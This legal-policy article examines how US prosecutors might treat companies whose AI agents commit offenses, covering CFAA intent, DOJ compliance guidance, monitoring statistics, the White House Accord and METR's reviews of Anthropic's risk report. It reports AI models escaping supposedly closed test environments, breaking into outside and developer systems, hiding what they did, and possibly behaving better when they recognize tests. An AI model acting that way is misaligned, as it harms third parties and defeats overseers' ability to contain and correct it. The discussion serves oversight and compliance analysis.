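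A prosecution for the first incident would most likely fail on intent. According to Johnson, department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the models to access Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who once led the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent", but the statute requires only intentional access, not malice.

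*Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a blog post, explains that the CFAA's offenses for careless damage all require intentional access first. They therefore don't cover a company that didn't intend its model to access another party's computers. The usual counterexample is Robert Morris, whose self-copying program disabled much of the early internet in 1988 and who was convicted although he had not meant to do damage. However, Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their models were contained.

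Even Ohm's thought experiment gives different results for the two companies. An OpenAI employee who broke out of a closed network and into another firm's systems would be in serious trouble, but an Anthropic employee whose instructions said everything on the network was simulated could plausibly answer that he did not know the target was real.

### The second time

By October the companies had plenty of warning. *OpenAI says rogue AI agents hacked its own systems* (Geo News, 2026) described two incidents inside OpenAI, in which some agents tried to conceal what they did. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported another outside the company. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Claude had submitted real web forms and that Anthropic had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.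 Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued to Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know. He thinks that after a second, third or fourth incident, a repeat is at least "knowing".

The companies know that such break-ins can happen, which is different from knowing that one is happening. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in roughly 141,000 test transcripts, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, an engineer starting a test isn't close to certain that the model will break into anything. But a company that ran another 141,000 tests would have about a 95% chance of at least one more break-in. Kenneth Simons argues in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) that knowing that a large activity will probably hurt someone is generally less culpable than knowing that a particular act will. On that view, repeated break-ins look more like recklessness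 than knowledge, and recklessness isn't enough for the access element of the CFAA.

When people learned of an incident matters more than when it happened. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026, before the others became public, but the company didn't find it until August, so it couldn't serve as a warning in the spring.

Criminal liability in a repeat case would depend on how people responded to the warning. If a developer rebuilds its test environment, has outsiders check it, and a model still gets out by a route nobody had considered, that is bad luck or, at worst, negligence. But if an engineer sees an alert that the model is inside a hospital's network and lets it run for another hour because the test is going well, from that moment a person has chosen to continue the access, and a CFAA charge becomes realistic.

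A manager who orders the alerts turned off so that nobody will have to report them falls in between. Her willful blindness could substitute for knowledge that the access was unauthorized, but it is much less clear that it could substitute for intent to gain access. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, was more confident than most of the lawyers in Tucker's article that the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. He added that prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company.

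Prosecutors had brought no charges by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). But a nonprofit had sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, according to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The plaintiff relies on a separate California law that stops defendants from arguing that AI "autonomously caused the harm". The hacking claim still alleges that OpenAI acted knowingly, however, and the plaintiff may find that as hard to prove as a prosecutor would.

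### Dangerous but legal

The break-ins at OpenAI itself show that criminal liability is a poor measure of how dangerous an AI system's conduct is. AI agents that break into their developer's systems and hide it are among safety researchers' biggest worries, because a more capable system might escape control altogether in the same way. But the computers belonged to OpenAI and there was no outside victim, so it would be hard to argue that the company had illegally hacked them. Knowingly making one false statement to a federal agency can be a felony, even if the statement is about a harmless chatbot.

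Much of what worries people about advanced AI is not a crime. In general, a company commits no federal crime by training a model that could help someone attack a power grid, releasing it with weak safeguards, or using it internally without monitoring it, as long as the company breaks no specific rule and doesn't intend to help an attacker. Prosecutors can't use the December 2026 memo in these cases. They can use it when people commit crimes with AI, when managers learn of a crime in progress and let it continue, when a company lies to the government about its systems, and in the few industries, such as banking, where the law requires a compliance program.

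Congress could change the law, and *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that it may need to, since hacking law was written for break-ins that a human intended. Mills reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Depending on what state of mind it required, such a law could make an escape like the one in July a possible offense, and prosecutors would then have reason to ask how the company had contained its models. The law would not by itself cover a dangerous model that never escaped.

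## What testing, monitoring and containment would meet the guidance?

Neither the ECCP nor the December 2026 memo lists approved controls, so a company has to choose controls that answer the prosecutors' open-ended questions, build them, and keep evidence that it did. The table pairs the main questions with six kinds of control.

| Control | What prosecutors ask | Evidence a company could show |
|---|---|---|
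| Testing before use | Does the AI work as intended, and against what human baseline? | A pass mark set in advance, the results, and the name of whoever approved the launch |
| Permissions and isolation | What did the company let the AI do, and who oversaw it? | A register of agents, their limits and their owners |
| Live monitoring | How quickly can the company detect and correct bad decisions? | Measured catch rates, false alarms and delays |
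| Incident response | How do managers learn of incidents and respond? | Saved logs, drill times, causes found, fixes retested |
| Independent checking | Can independent personnel reconstruct what an agent did? | Audits by people who didn't build the system |
| Board reporting | Do leaders understand the risks and pay for controls? | Minutes, figures, budget requests and the replies |

Two published frameworks supply some of the detail. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In practice, a company decides who is responsible, works out where it uses AI and what could go wrong, tests for those problems, and acts on the results. ISO/IEC 42001, from two international standards bodies, sets requirements for managing AI, and a company can hire an outside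 certifier to confirm that it meets them.

*AI and Corporate Compliance*, a guide from the law firm Haynes Boone, says many companies already use the NIST and ISO frameworks and suggests that doing so may help a company show good faith in an investigation. But using them wouldn't be enough to show that a company's controls meet the guidance. NIST leaves each company to decide how much risk to tolerate, and an ISO certificate covers how a company manages its AI, so an agent at a certified company can still behave badly.

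Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI agent to prepare, submit and correct claims to insurers, including government health programs. The chain worries most that the agent will bill for medicine no customer collected.

### Testing before use

Before launch, the chain writes down what the agent is for and what it must never do. It runs the agent on several thousand old claims for which it already knows the right answer, including awkward ones, such as a claim for a customer who collected half a prescription. It also gives the agent conflicting instructions. For example, a tester tells the agent to raise revenue by 5% and checks whether it starts billing for uncollected medicine. Prosecutors won't accept an instruction to follow the law as proof that a system does so, so testing what the agent does when the law conflicts with a sales target helps the chain more than writing a longer instruction.

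People who didn't build the agent should help test it, as NIST recommends, because builders tend to test for the failures they have already thought of. Someone should also set the pass mark before seeing the results. The obvious mark is the error rate of the clerks who used to do the work. If the chain never measured that rate, it can give the same thousand old claims to clerks and to the agent, and have a pharmacist grade both sets of answers without knowing which is which.

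Even careful testing can miss faults that are rare but serious at scale. An agent that acts improperly once in every 1,000 actions has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 test cases without a fault, and about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000. If that agent takes a million actions a month, about 1,000 of them will be improper.

A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. A deployer can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real work, but it can't be sure the model won't recognize them.

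Prosecutors have not said how many tests are enough, what error rate they would tolerate, or how often a company should retest. A sensible rule is to retest whenever the model, its instructions or its permissions change. The model's provider may release a new version every few months, and the chain's old test results would then apply to software it no longer uses.

### Permissions and isolation

A company can't limit an agent it doesn't know about. Haynes Boone advises companies to identify everywhere they use AI, including "shadow AI", the tools that employees use without the company's knowledge. The company can record what it finds in a simple register that lists each agent's purpose, the person responsible for it, the systems it can reach and the largest transaction it can make.

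The chain gives the billing agent only the access its job needs. The agent can read the records of which customers collected their medicine but can't edit them, because doing so could make a false claim look true. It can submit claims of up to $500 by itself and needs a pharmacist's approval for larger ones. It has its own login, so nobody later confuses its actions with an employee's. The person on duty can stop it without shutting down the tills. NIST recommends having a way to switch off a system that strays from its intended use and assigning people to do it. The chain should test the switch from time to time to check that it works.

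Human approval is often a weaker control than it looks. A pharmacist who reviews 600 claims in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, and if nearly all are fine, she will probably stop reading closely. The pharmacy chain can measure this by adding a few false claims to her queue. If she approves most of the false claims, the chain needs to send her fewer claims or stop counting her approval as a control.

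Isolation matters most when developers test models for dangerous abilities, because they often turn off the usual safeguards to do so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests of its Claude Mythos 5 model by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. The institute has since changed the practice.

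In Anthropic's incidents, a configuration mistake had connected a supposedly closed environment to the internet. A careful developer would record the reason for any internet access a test needs. Before each run, it would also confirm from inside the environment that the model cannot reach anything it shouldn't. How strong the isolation should be for a model of a given ability is still an open question.

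### Live monitoring

Suppose the billing agent goes live and takes 1,000,000 actions a month, of which 0.1% are improper. The chain has every action checked by a separate monitoring program, which catches 92% of the improper actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the proper ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Proper | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
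| Total | 5,915 | 994,085 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 16% of the alerts are real (920 out of 5,915). Because there are 999 proper actions for every improper one, even a 0.5% false alarm rate produces more than five false alarms for every real alert.

Reading all of these alerts at five minutes each takes about 490 hours a month, which is full-time work for three people. If those people get tired and wrongly dismiss one real alert in ten, another 92 improper actions get through, and the total missed rises from 80 to 172. The software still flags 92% of improper actions, but the company stops only about 83%. A prosecutor would care about the company's figure, and a firm that quotes the software vendor's figure may never have calculated its own.

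The chain could make the program less sensitive. If it caught 80% of improper actions and flagged only 0.1% of proper ones, reviewers would have about 1,800 alerts to read, and 44% of them would be real. The program would also miss 200 improper actions a month instead of 80. Either setting is defensible if someone chose it for a reason and recorded that reason at the time. The chain could also hold large claims until a person has reviewed them and check small ones afterward, so that the fastest monitoring covers the most expensive mistakes.

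The chain's practical way to measure how many violations its program catches is to plant some. It mixes 200 false claims into the agent's normal work, blocks them before they reach an insurer, and counts how many the program flags. If the program flags 184, its estimated catch rate is 92%. The chain can't calculate this rate from alerts alone, because they show only what the program found. Checking a random sample of unflagged actions wouldn't help much either. Only about one in 12,400 of those is improper, so a sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none.

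The program caught 184 of the 200 planted violations, or 92%, but a different 200 would probably give a slightly different count. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty, puts the true rate at roughly 87% to 95%. The program could therefore be missing 50 to 130 improper actions a month. If the chain planted 2,000 violations and the program caught the same share, the interval would narrow to about 91% to 93%.

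Those ranges apply only to violations like the ones the chain planted. If all 200 were claims for uncollected medicine, the chain has learned nothing about whether the program would detect the agent switching customers to a more expensive brand. If an engineer made the 200 by changing the names and dates in five examples, the chain has run closer to five tests than 200. An agent may also break the rules in a way nobody thought to plant. The chain should therefore report, along with its 92%, who designed the violations, what kinds they were, and which version of the model was running.

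No one has said what catch rate is good enough. An agent that bills the government needs a higher rate than one that answers questions about opening hours. Once the chain's managers know that about 80 improper claims probably go undetected each month, they also need a plan for finding those claims and repaying the money.

### Incident response

Like the ECCP, the December 2026 memo gives credit for catching misconduct early, according to Smalley.

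Suppose a reviewer at the pharmacy chain notices that the agent has billed for 40 uncollected prescriptions at one branch. She should already know whom to call, and that person should have the authority to stop the agent. Before anyone changes anything, staff turn off automatic deletion and save the logs, the agent's instructions and the model version. They look for the same fault at other branches and repay the insurers. Once they think they have found the cause, they test the repaired agent on the same 40 prescriptions and on similar new ones before restarting it. Meanwhile, lawyers consider whether to report the matter to the government.

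The chain could show prosecutors how long each step took, especially the time from the first false claim to the alert and from the alert to the stop. It could measure these times before a real incident by running a drill once or twice a year.

Companies can easily underestimate how thorough a search for similar cases must be. Anthropic relied on an AI agent for its first search, partly to disclose any incidents quickly, and the agent missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap, and the fourth incident, only because they were gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about their safety. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found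 the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding the four known incidents again is a very small test of whether the search catches what it should. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and the people who designed this search already knew what the four looked like. Anthropic also had Claude review the conduct of Claude models. That may be unavoidable with 9.2 million transcripts, but the reviewer could share the blind spots of the models it reviewed. Still, Anthropic can explain what it searched, how, and what it missed the first time, and many companies would struggle to give prosecutors that much.

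The Justice Department sets no time limit for responding to incidents and leaves companies to decide what counts as one. A company should probably record an agent's failed attempt to open the payroll database, even though it did no harm, because the attempt may show how the agent would behave with more access.

### Independent checking and the board

Each quarter, an internal auditor could test whether independent personnel can reconstruct the billing agent's actions. She would pick 20 of its claims at random and rebuild what happened from the records, without help from the engineers who built the agent, who know it best but have the most to lose if it fails an audit. If she can reconstruct only 17, the chain learns that its records have gaps before a prosecutor does. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits at planned intervals, along with regular reviews by top management.

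An outside tester usually costs more and knows less about the business than an internal one, but doesn't depend on the company's executives for promotion. The Justice Department has not said when an internal check is no longer enough, so that depends on the risk. A small pharmacy might reasonably pay for one outside test a year of the agent that handles its money, and none of the agent that orders its stock.

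Directors need figures they can act on. It would help them to know that about 80 improper claims probably got through, that the reviewers are two weeks behind, and that the compliance officer has asked for two more reviewers. Hearing only that the monitoring program flagged 5,915 actions last month gives them nothing to decide. In October 2026 Tysen Duva, the head of the Criminal Division, called it critically important for boards and executives to approve ample resources for compliance (Appel 2026, *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*). If the directors refuse the compliance officer's request, the minutes will show that they knew about the backlog.

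### The Accord

Companies that train frontier models, the most advanced AI models, have a more specific pattern to follow. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits.

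1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they are aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims their developers intended. This monitoring runs through training and deployment and covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, citing a White House statement, describes this team as "empowered".
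3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The internal team is useful because safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks. A team that regularly fed test material to each classifier might have found it much sooner.

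The Accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. It has no deadlines or penalties, so a company that hired its first outside auditor in 2029 would not clearly have broken it. Published accounts of its terms also leave open how much an auditor should see and who counts as independent. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start". The signatories left room for later laws or regulations and agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

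Attorney General Blanche called the Accord informative, and so gave it a use its signatories may not have intended. Prosecutors have to decide whether a company's controls were reasonable, and they need something to compare them with. A page where six leading companies describe the controls they should have is an obvious place to look.

The comparison is most awkward for the signatories, which can hardly argue that outside audits are excessive or impractical after promising the president to have them. If prosecutors investigated a signatory two years later and found no auditor, they couldn't charge it with breaking the Accord, but they could ask why it had none and count a poor answer against its compliance program. Telling investors it had an auditor when it didn't would be worse, because that could be fraud.

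The Accord doesn't cover the pharmacy chain, which hasn't signed it and doesn't train models. The chain's lawyers might still copy the Accord's structure, which costs little at a small scale. One person runs the controls, another checks them, an outsider tests them once a year, and the directors hear from all three.

The signatories' regular meetings could weaken the comparison, because the companies will be writing the standards that prosecutors may later use to judge them. If they aim low, a weak program could pass for a normal one. Prosecutors can always ask for more than the standards contain, but a prosecutor who has spent her career on bank fraud may not realize the standards are weak unless someone with technical knowledge tells her.

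### A developer under review

Anthropic's 186-page risk report from August 2026 shows the kind of evidence a developer might have. It covers three dangers, which the LessWrong forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the first danger "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

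Anthropic gives four reasons for that rating. Its models are unlikely to be very capable of doing harm unnoticed. The misalignment it knows about should do little harm. A severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, and that the company has missed, is very unlikely. If a model did turn out to be misaligned, monitoring and blocking would probably prevent a catastrophe. The company is less sure of this last point for a severe misalignment it has missed, which is the case where containment would matter most. It considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work in that case.

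On 20 October, METR published an outside review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't inspect the monitoring systems themselves. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, none of which altered a conclusion.

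The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

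Jurkovic and colleagues therefore agreed with Anthropic's rating without endorsing its controls. Risk can be low despite poor controls if a model lacks the ability to do serious harm. But the abilities of AI models have been growing quickly, so a rating that depends on their limits could soon be out of date, and it makes sense to examine the controls before then. Better monitoring would give the company a reason for confidence that still applies to the next model.

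On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much better access, including extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for Anthropic's models as of 15 July. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Such a threshold is useful only if the company can tell when a model has crossed it.

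The terms of this second review were also better for outside readers. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. When a company can veto publication, readers see only the reviews it allows. A prosecutor comparing two companies' outside reviews should ask what each reviewer saw and who could stop publication, since a favorable review may be worth less than a critical one if its terms were more restrictive.

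Other developers have some experience of this kind of scrutiny. Google, Meta and OpenAI took part alongside Anthropic in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Developers may also give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release, under a framework that President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to develop in June 2026 (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

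A prosecutor would learn little from METR's reviews about whether Anthropic obeys the law. METR was assessing the risk of catastrophe, and a model could misstate the value of imported shoes every day without changing METR's conclusions. The reviews would be much more useful for judging the company's controls and its honesty about them. Anthropic allowed the publication of a critical review that it could have blocked. Its risk report also discloses lapses, including one in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, as the contents list of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* shows. A prosecutor might trust such a company more, although the same documents could help her build a case against it. She would also want to know why Anthropic left some examples about its monitoring out of the public version, though there could be a good security reason.

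Since the October review, Anthropic's managers have known that outside experts doubted its monitoring. If one of its agents took part in a crime a year later that better monitoring would have caught, prosecutors would ask what the managers had done since the review. If they had strengthened the monitoring, measured it with planted violations and invited METR back, the company could argue that its program worked as it should, even though it failed that time. If they had merely filed the review, prosecutors would have good reason to call it a paper program.

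## Why would guidance without legal force change what companies do?

Prosecutors can't order a company to pay for monitoring and outside reviews. They can only treat it better or worse after a crime. That may not be enough incentive, because a company that looks hard for misconduct will find more of it, and prosecutors can use what it finds against it.

### The penalty for looking

A company is strictly liable for its employees' crimes, because having a compliance program is no defense. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, showed that a company can save money under this rule by not monitoring its employees. Monitoring deters some employees, which lowers the fines a company can expect. But it also makes the government more likely to learn of the misconduct that still happens, which raises those expected fines.

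In the paper's example, if the company doesn't monitor its employees, five of them break the law and the government catches one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. If it does monitor them, three break the law but the government catches half, so it expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of the monitoring.

The same thing happens with more realistic sums. The figures below are invented, and the penalty for the crime is $500 million.

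| | No monitoring | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misconduct | 10% | 6% |
| Chance the government detects it | 20% | 60% |
| Expected penalty | $10m | $18m |
| Cost of monitoring | $0 | $5m |
| Total expected cost | $10m | $23m |

If the crime would do $500 million of harm to other people, spending $5 million on monitoring prevents an expected $20 million of that harm. The public would want the company to monitor, but the company is $13 million better off if it doesn't. Increasing the penalty makes this worse. With a $1 billion penalty, the company expects to pay $20 million if it doesn't monitor and $41 million if it does.

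The argument requires only some risk that the government will learn what the company knows. Prosecutors can subpoena a company's records, and a company has no right to withhold them on the ground that they incriminate it. Employees may also report what they have seen, sometimes for a reward.

Arlen and Kraakman distinguish measures that make misconduct harder from measures that make it easier to detect. Strict liability works well for the first kind. A company that denies its AI agent access to the payroll database reduces the misconduct it could be liable for without creating evidence against itself. Logs and live monitoring do create such evidence, so they are the controls that companies most need another incentive to adopt.

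Arlen and Kraakman's solution is to set high penalties and reduce them for companies that monitor, investigate and report. If *c* is the share of the penalty that prosecutors take off, monitoring pays in the example when

18 × (1 − *c*) + 5 < 10,

which means that *c* must be above about 72%. A credit of 50% leaves the monitoring company with an expected cost of $14 million, which is still too much. Generous credit also changes the effect of a larger penalty. With 50% off, monitoring would pay if the penalty were above $2.5 billion. With less than about 44% off, no penalty is large enough.

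They would still make a well-run company pay a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. If a crime does $60 million of harm and the government detects 60% of such crimes, the fine is $100 million, so over many crimes the company pays for all the harm it causes. Otherwise, a business that does a lot of harm despite good monitoring would look more profitable than it really is, and would grow too large.

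The argument needs some adjustment for AI. Employees behave better when they expect their employer to catch and punish them, but a company can't deter an AI agent by threatening to fire it. Monitoring reduces an agent's misconduct only if the company uses it to block bad actions or repair the system. Blocking might prevent more misconduct than deterrence. If monitoring cut the chance of misconduct to 2% instead of 6%, a credit of about 17% would be enough to make the company monitor, and at 1% it would monitor without any credit.

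A company may also monitor its AI agents for its own reasons. A bank will watch an agent that could lose the bank's money, whether or not prosecutors give credit for doing so. That credit matters most where misconduct is profitable for the company, as when a billing agent overcharges insurers.

Arlen and Kraakman also warn that credit works poorly when nobody can say in advance what good monitoring is, especially if an industry has no standard technology for it. AI monitoring is in roughly that position. A company that sees an 80% chance of a 75% credit and a 20% chance of none expects an average credit of 60%, so in the example it wouldn't monitor.

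### What prosecutors offer

Prosecutors give credit mainly under the Department of Justice's corporate enforcement policy of March 2026, which covers all corporate criminal cases except antitrust ones. The policy offers three levels of leniency.

- A company that reports its crime, cooperates and puts things right gets a declination, unless there are aggravating circumstances. It pays no criminal fine but, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, still has to give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims where that applies.
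- A company that narrowly misses those conditions generally gets a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, without a monitor. Its fine is 50% to 75% below the low end of the range in the Sentencing Guidelines, as Paul, Weiss explain.
- For any other company, prosecutors decide the outcome case by case and generally take off no more than 50%.

In the example above, a company that monitors and is sure of a declination has an expected cost of $5 million, half of what it would be without monitoring. If the company gets a 75% reduction instead of a declination, its expected cost is $9.5 million, so monitoring saves little, and with a 50% reduction it saves nothing.

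Those comparisons assume that a company that never monitored pays the full penalty. But it can also cooperate after prosecutors catch it, and might get 50% off. Its expected cost then falls from $10 million to $5 million, and even a guaranteed declination only makes monitoring break even. Leniency toward companies that did nothing until they were caught therefore weakens the reason to monitor.

A company that has found a crime also has to decide whether to report it. If it is confident of a declination, the decision is easy. If it expects a 75% reduction in its fine, reporting saves money only if the government would otherwise have had more than a 25% chance of finding out. With a 50% reduction, that chance must be above 50%. Whistleblowers make discovery more likely. By late 2025 the Criminal Division had received about 1,100 tips under an awards program that began in August 2024, according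 to Womble Bond Dickinson. To use the policy's whistleblower exception, a company must tell the department about misconduct as soon as reasonably practicable after an employee reports it internally, and within 120 days at most.

The policy rewards companies more for reporting, cooperating and fixing problems than for having a compliance program. But a company can't report what it hasn't found, and it will struggle to provide the facts about an AI agent if it has deleted the agent's logs. The December 2026 memo also gives credit for early detection, as Smalley reported, but doesn't specify a percentage.

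A company also has to report to the right office. Paul, Weiss notes that telling only a regulator, a civil enforcement agency or a state government generally doesn't count as voluntary disclosure, though prosecutors may give some credit for it. An AI developer that reported a break-in by its models only to a state safety agency could therefore lose its best chance of a declination.

### What a judge takes off

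The policy's discounts start from the fine range in the Sentencing Guidelines. The base fine is the largest of the company's gain, the victims' loss and an amount from a table of offenses. The company's culpability score starts at 5 and rises for factors such as the involvement of senior people, past offenses and obstruction. An effective compliance program lowers the score by 3 points, and promptly reporting the crime, cooperating and accepting responsibility can together lower it by up to 5.

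The score determines the multipliers for the low and high ends of the fine range. At a score of 8 they are 1.6 and 3.2, so a base fine of $100 million becomes $160 million to $320 million. At a score of 5 they are 1 and 2, so the range is $100 million to $200 million. The table compares the effect of this 3-point difference with the enforcement policy's discounts, assuming prosecutors apply those discounts to the low end of the range.

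| Outcome, with a base fine of $100m | Score 8 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence within the guidelines range | $160m to $320m | $100m to $200m |
| Caught first, then cooperated (at most 50% off) | $80m or more | $50m or more |
| Near miss (50% to 75% off) | $40m to $80m | $25m to $50m |
| Declination | No fine | No fine |

The 3 points for an effective compliance program are worth at least $60 million after a conviction, which would pay for a lot of monitoring, but judges have almost never awarded them. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) reports that only 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced in federal courts over thirty years, or about 0.2%, had their scores reduced for such a program.

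Of the companies, 89.6% had no compliance program to get credit for. That leaves roughly 500 that did, and judges gave the reduction to about one in 47 of those. The rules make it hard to get. A company loses the reduction if it unreasonably delays reporting the crime, and usually also if senior executives took part, which is one of the main things that raises a score to 8.

Grilli and colleagues suggest that the lack of an effective program may contribute to prosecution. Their figures can't establish this, because 70.4% of the offenders had fewer than 50 employees, and firms that small probably seldom have formal programs whether or not they break the law. The figures also leave out companies that received declinations or complied with non-prosecution agreements, which should have the better programs. The 11 cases are therefore weak evidence of how much a good program helps before sentencing.

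The 3-point reduction in a company's culpability score is probably not enough reason to build a compliance program. Prosecutors' decision whether to charge the company matters more, partly because avoiding a conviction is worth more than a smaller fine. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, lost most of its clients after prosecutors indicted it in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. An AI developer that sells to the government could lose its contracts in a similar way, and a lower culpability score wouldn't restore them.

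### Directors who can be sued

The company pays the fines, but managers have to find the money for monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that managers in a publicly traded company bear much of that cost without directly bearing the liability. A manager who expects to change jobs in two years may reasonably prefer to spend the money on sales.

Directors have a more personal reason to care, at least in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, shareholders sued the directors of a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Judge William Allen approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting legal problems to them. One of his reasons was that a sensible director would take into account the penalties in the Sentencing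 Guidelines and the reductions they offer. The Guidelines thus helped shape a duty that applies to directors even when their company has not been charged with a crime.

For years such claims rarely succeeded, because shareholders had to show bad faith and not just carelessness. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Three people had died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. The company's managers had received reports of contamination, but the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety, and no committee was responsible for it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed, stressing that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

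One could easily argue that controls on AI models are just as central to a company that makes nothing else. A shareholder's lawyer could compare the prosecutors' questions with the board's minutes and ask when the directors had discussed them. But in 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers, because the shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith or let the company break the law. Directors would therefore face more risk over an AI agent that might submit false claims than over a model that is dangerous but legal.

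This effect on AI controls is still expected rather than observed. Delaware's courts don't appear to have decided an oversight case about AI yet. Governance Intelligence's *DOJ unveils nationwide policy to boost corporate self-reporting* (2026) predicted that the March policy would put more pressure on boards and general counsel (companies' chief lawyers), but the prediction was about corporate crime in general.

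### From a question to a checklist

The best-documented way the guidance reaches companies that use AI is through lawyers and compliance officers. The Criminal Division chose to address that audience in 2024, when Nicole Argentieri spoke about the AI questions in a keynote address to the annual conference of the Society of Corporate Compliance & Ethics, as Corporate Compliance Insights reported. Many of the people who would have to answer the questions heard about them there.

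The December 2026 memo spread just as fast. The next day, Compliance Week ran *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026), a headline that presents the memo as a standard companies have to meet, despite its disclaimers. Robinson, also writing the next day, pointed specialists in cybersecurity, privacy and legal evidence to the memo's questions about records and zero data retention.

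A question can become a requirement without anyone deciding that it should. Prosecutors ask what baseline of human decision-making a company uses to assess its AI. A law firm summarizes this for clients and recommends that they "establish a human baseline". A consultant adds a row for it to a spreadsheet, and an internal auditor marks down any department that leaves it blank. By then the pharmacy chain's managers may believe that the law requires them to measure their clerks' error rate, though nobody in the government has said so.

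The people at each step have reasons to pass the recommendation on. A lawyer who leaves out a control that later turns out to matter may lose a client, while one who recommends an unnecessary control costs the client some money but probably hears no complaint. The guidance also helps compliance officers win budgets, because they can mention that prosecutors ask about refused funding requests. A chief executive can still refuse, but has to consider how the refusal would look.

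Checklists spread good practices to companies that would never read the ECCP, but filling them in doesn't require the judgment that the original questions called for. For example, the chain can enter a human baseline measured on ten easy claims, and the auditor may accept it.

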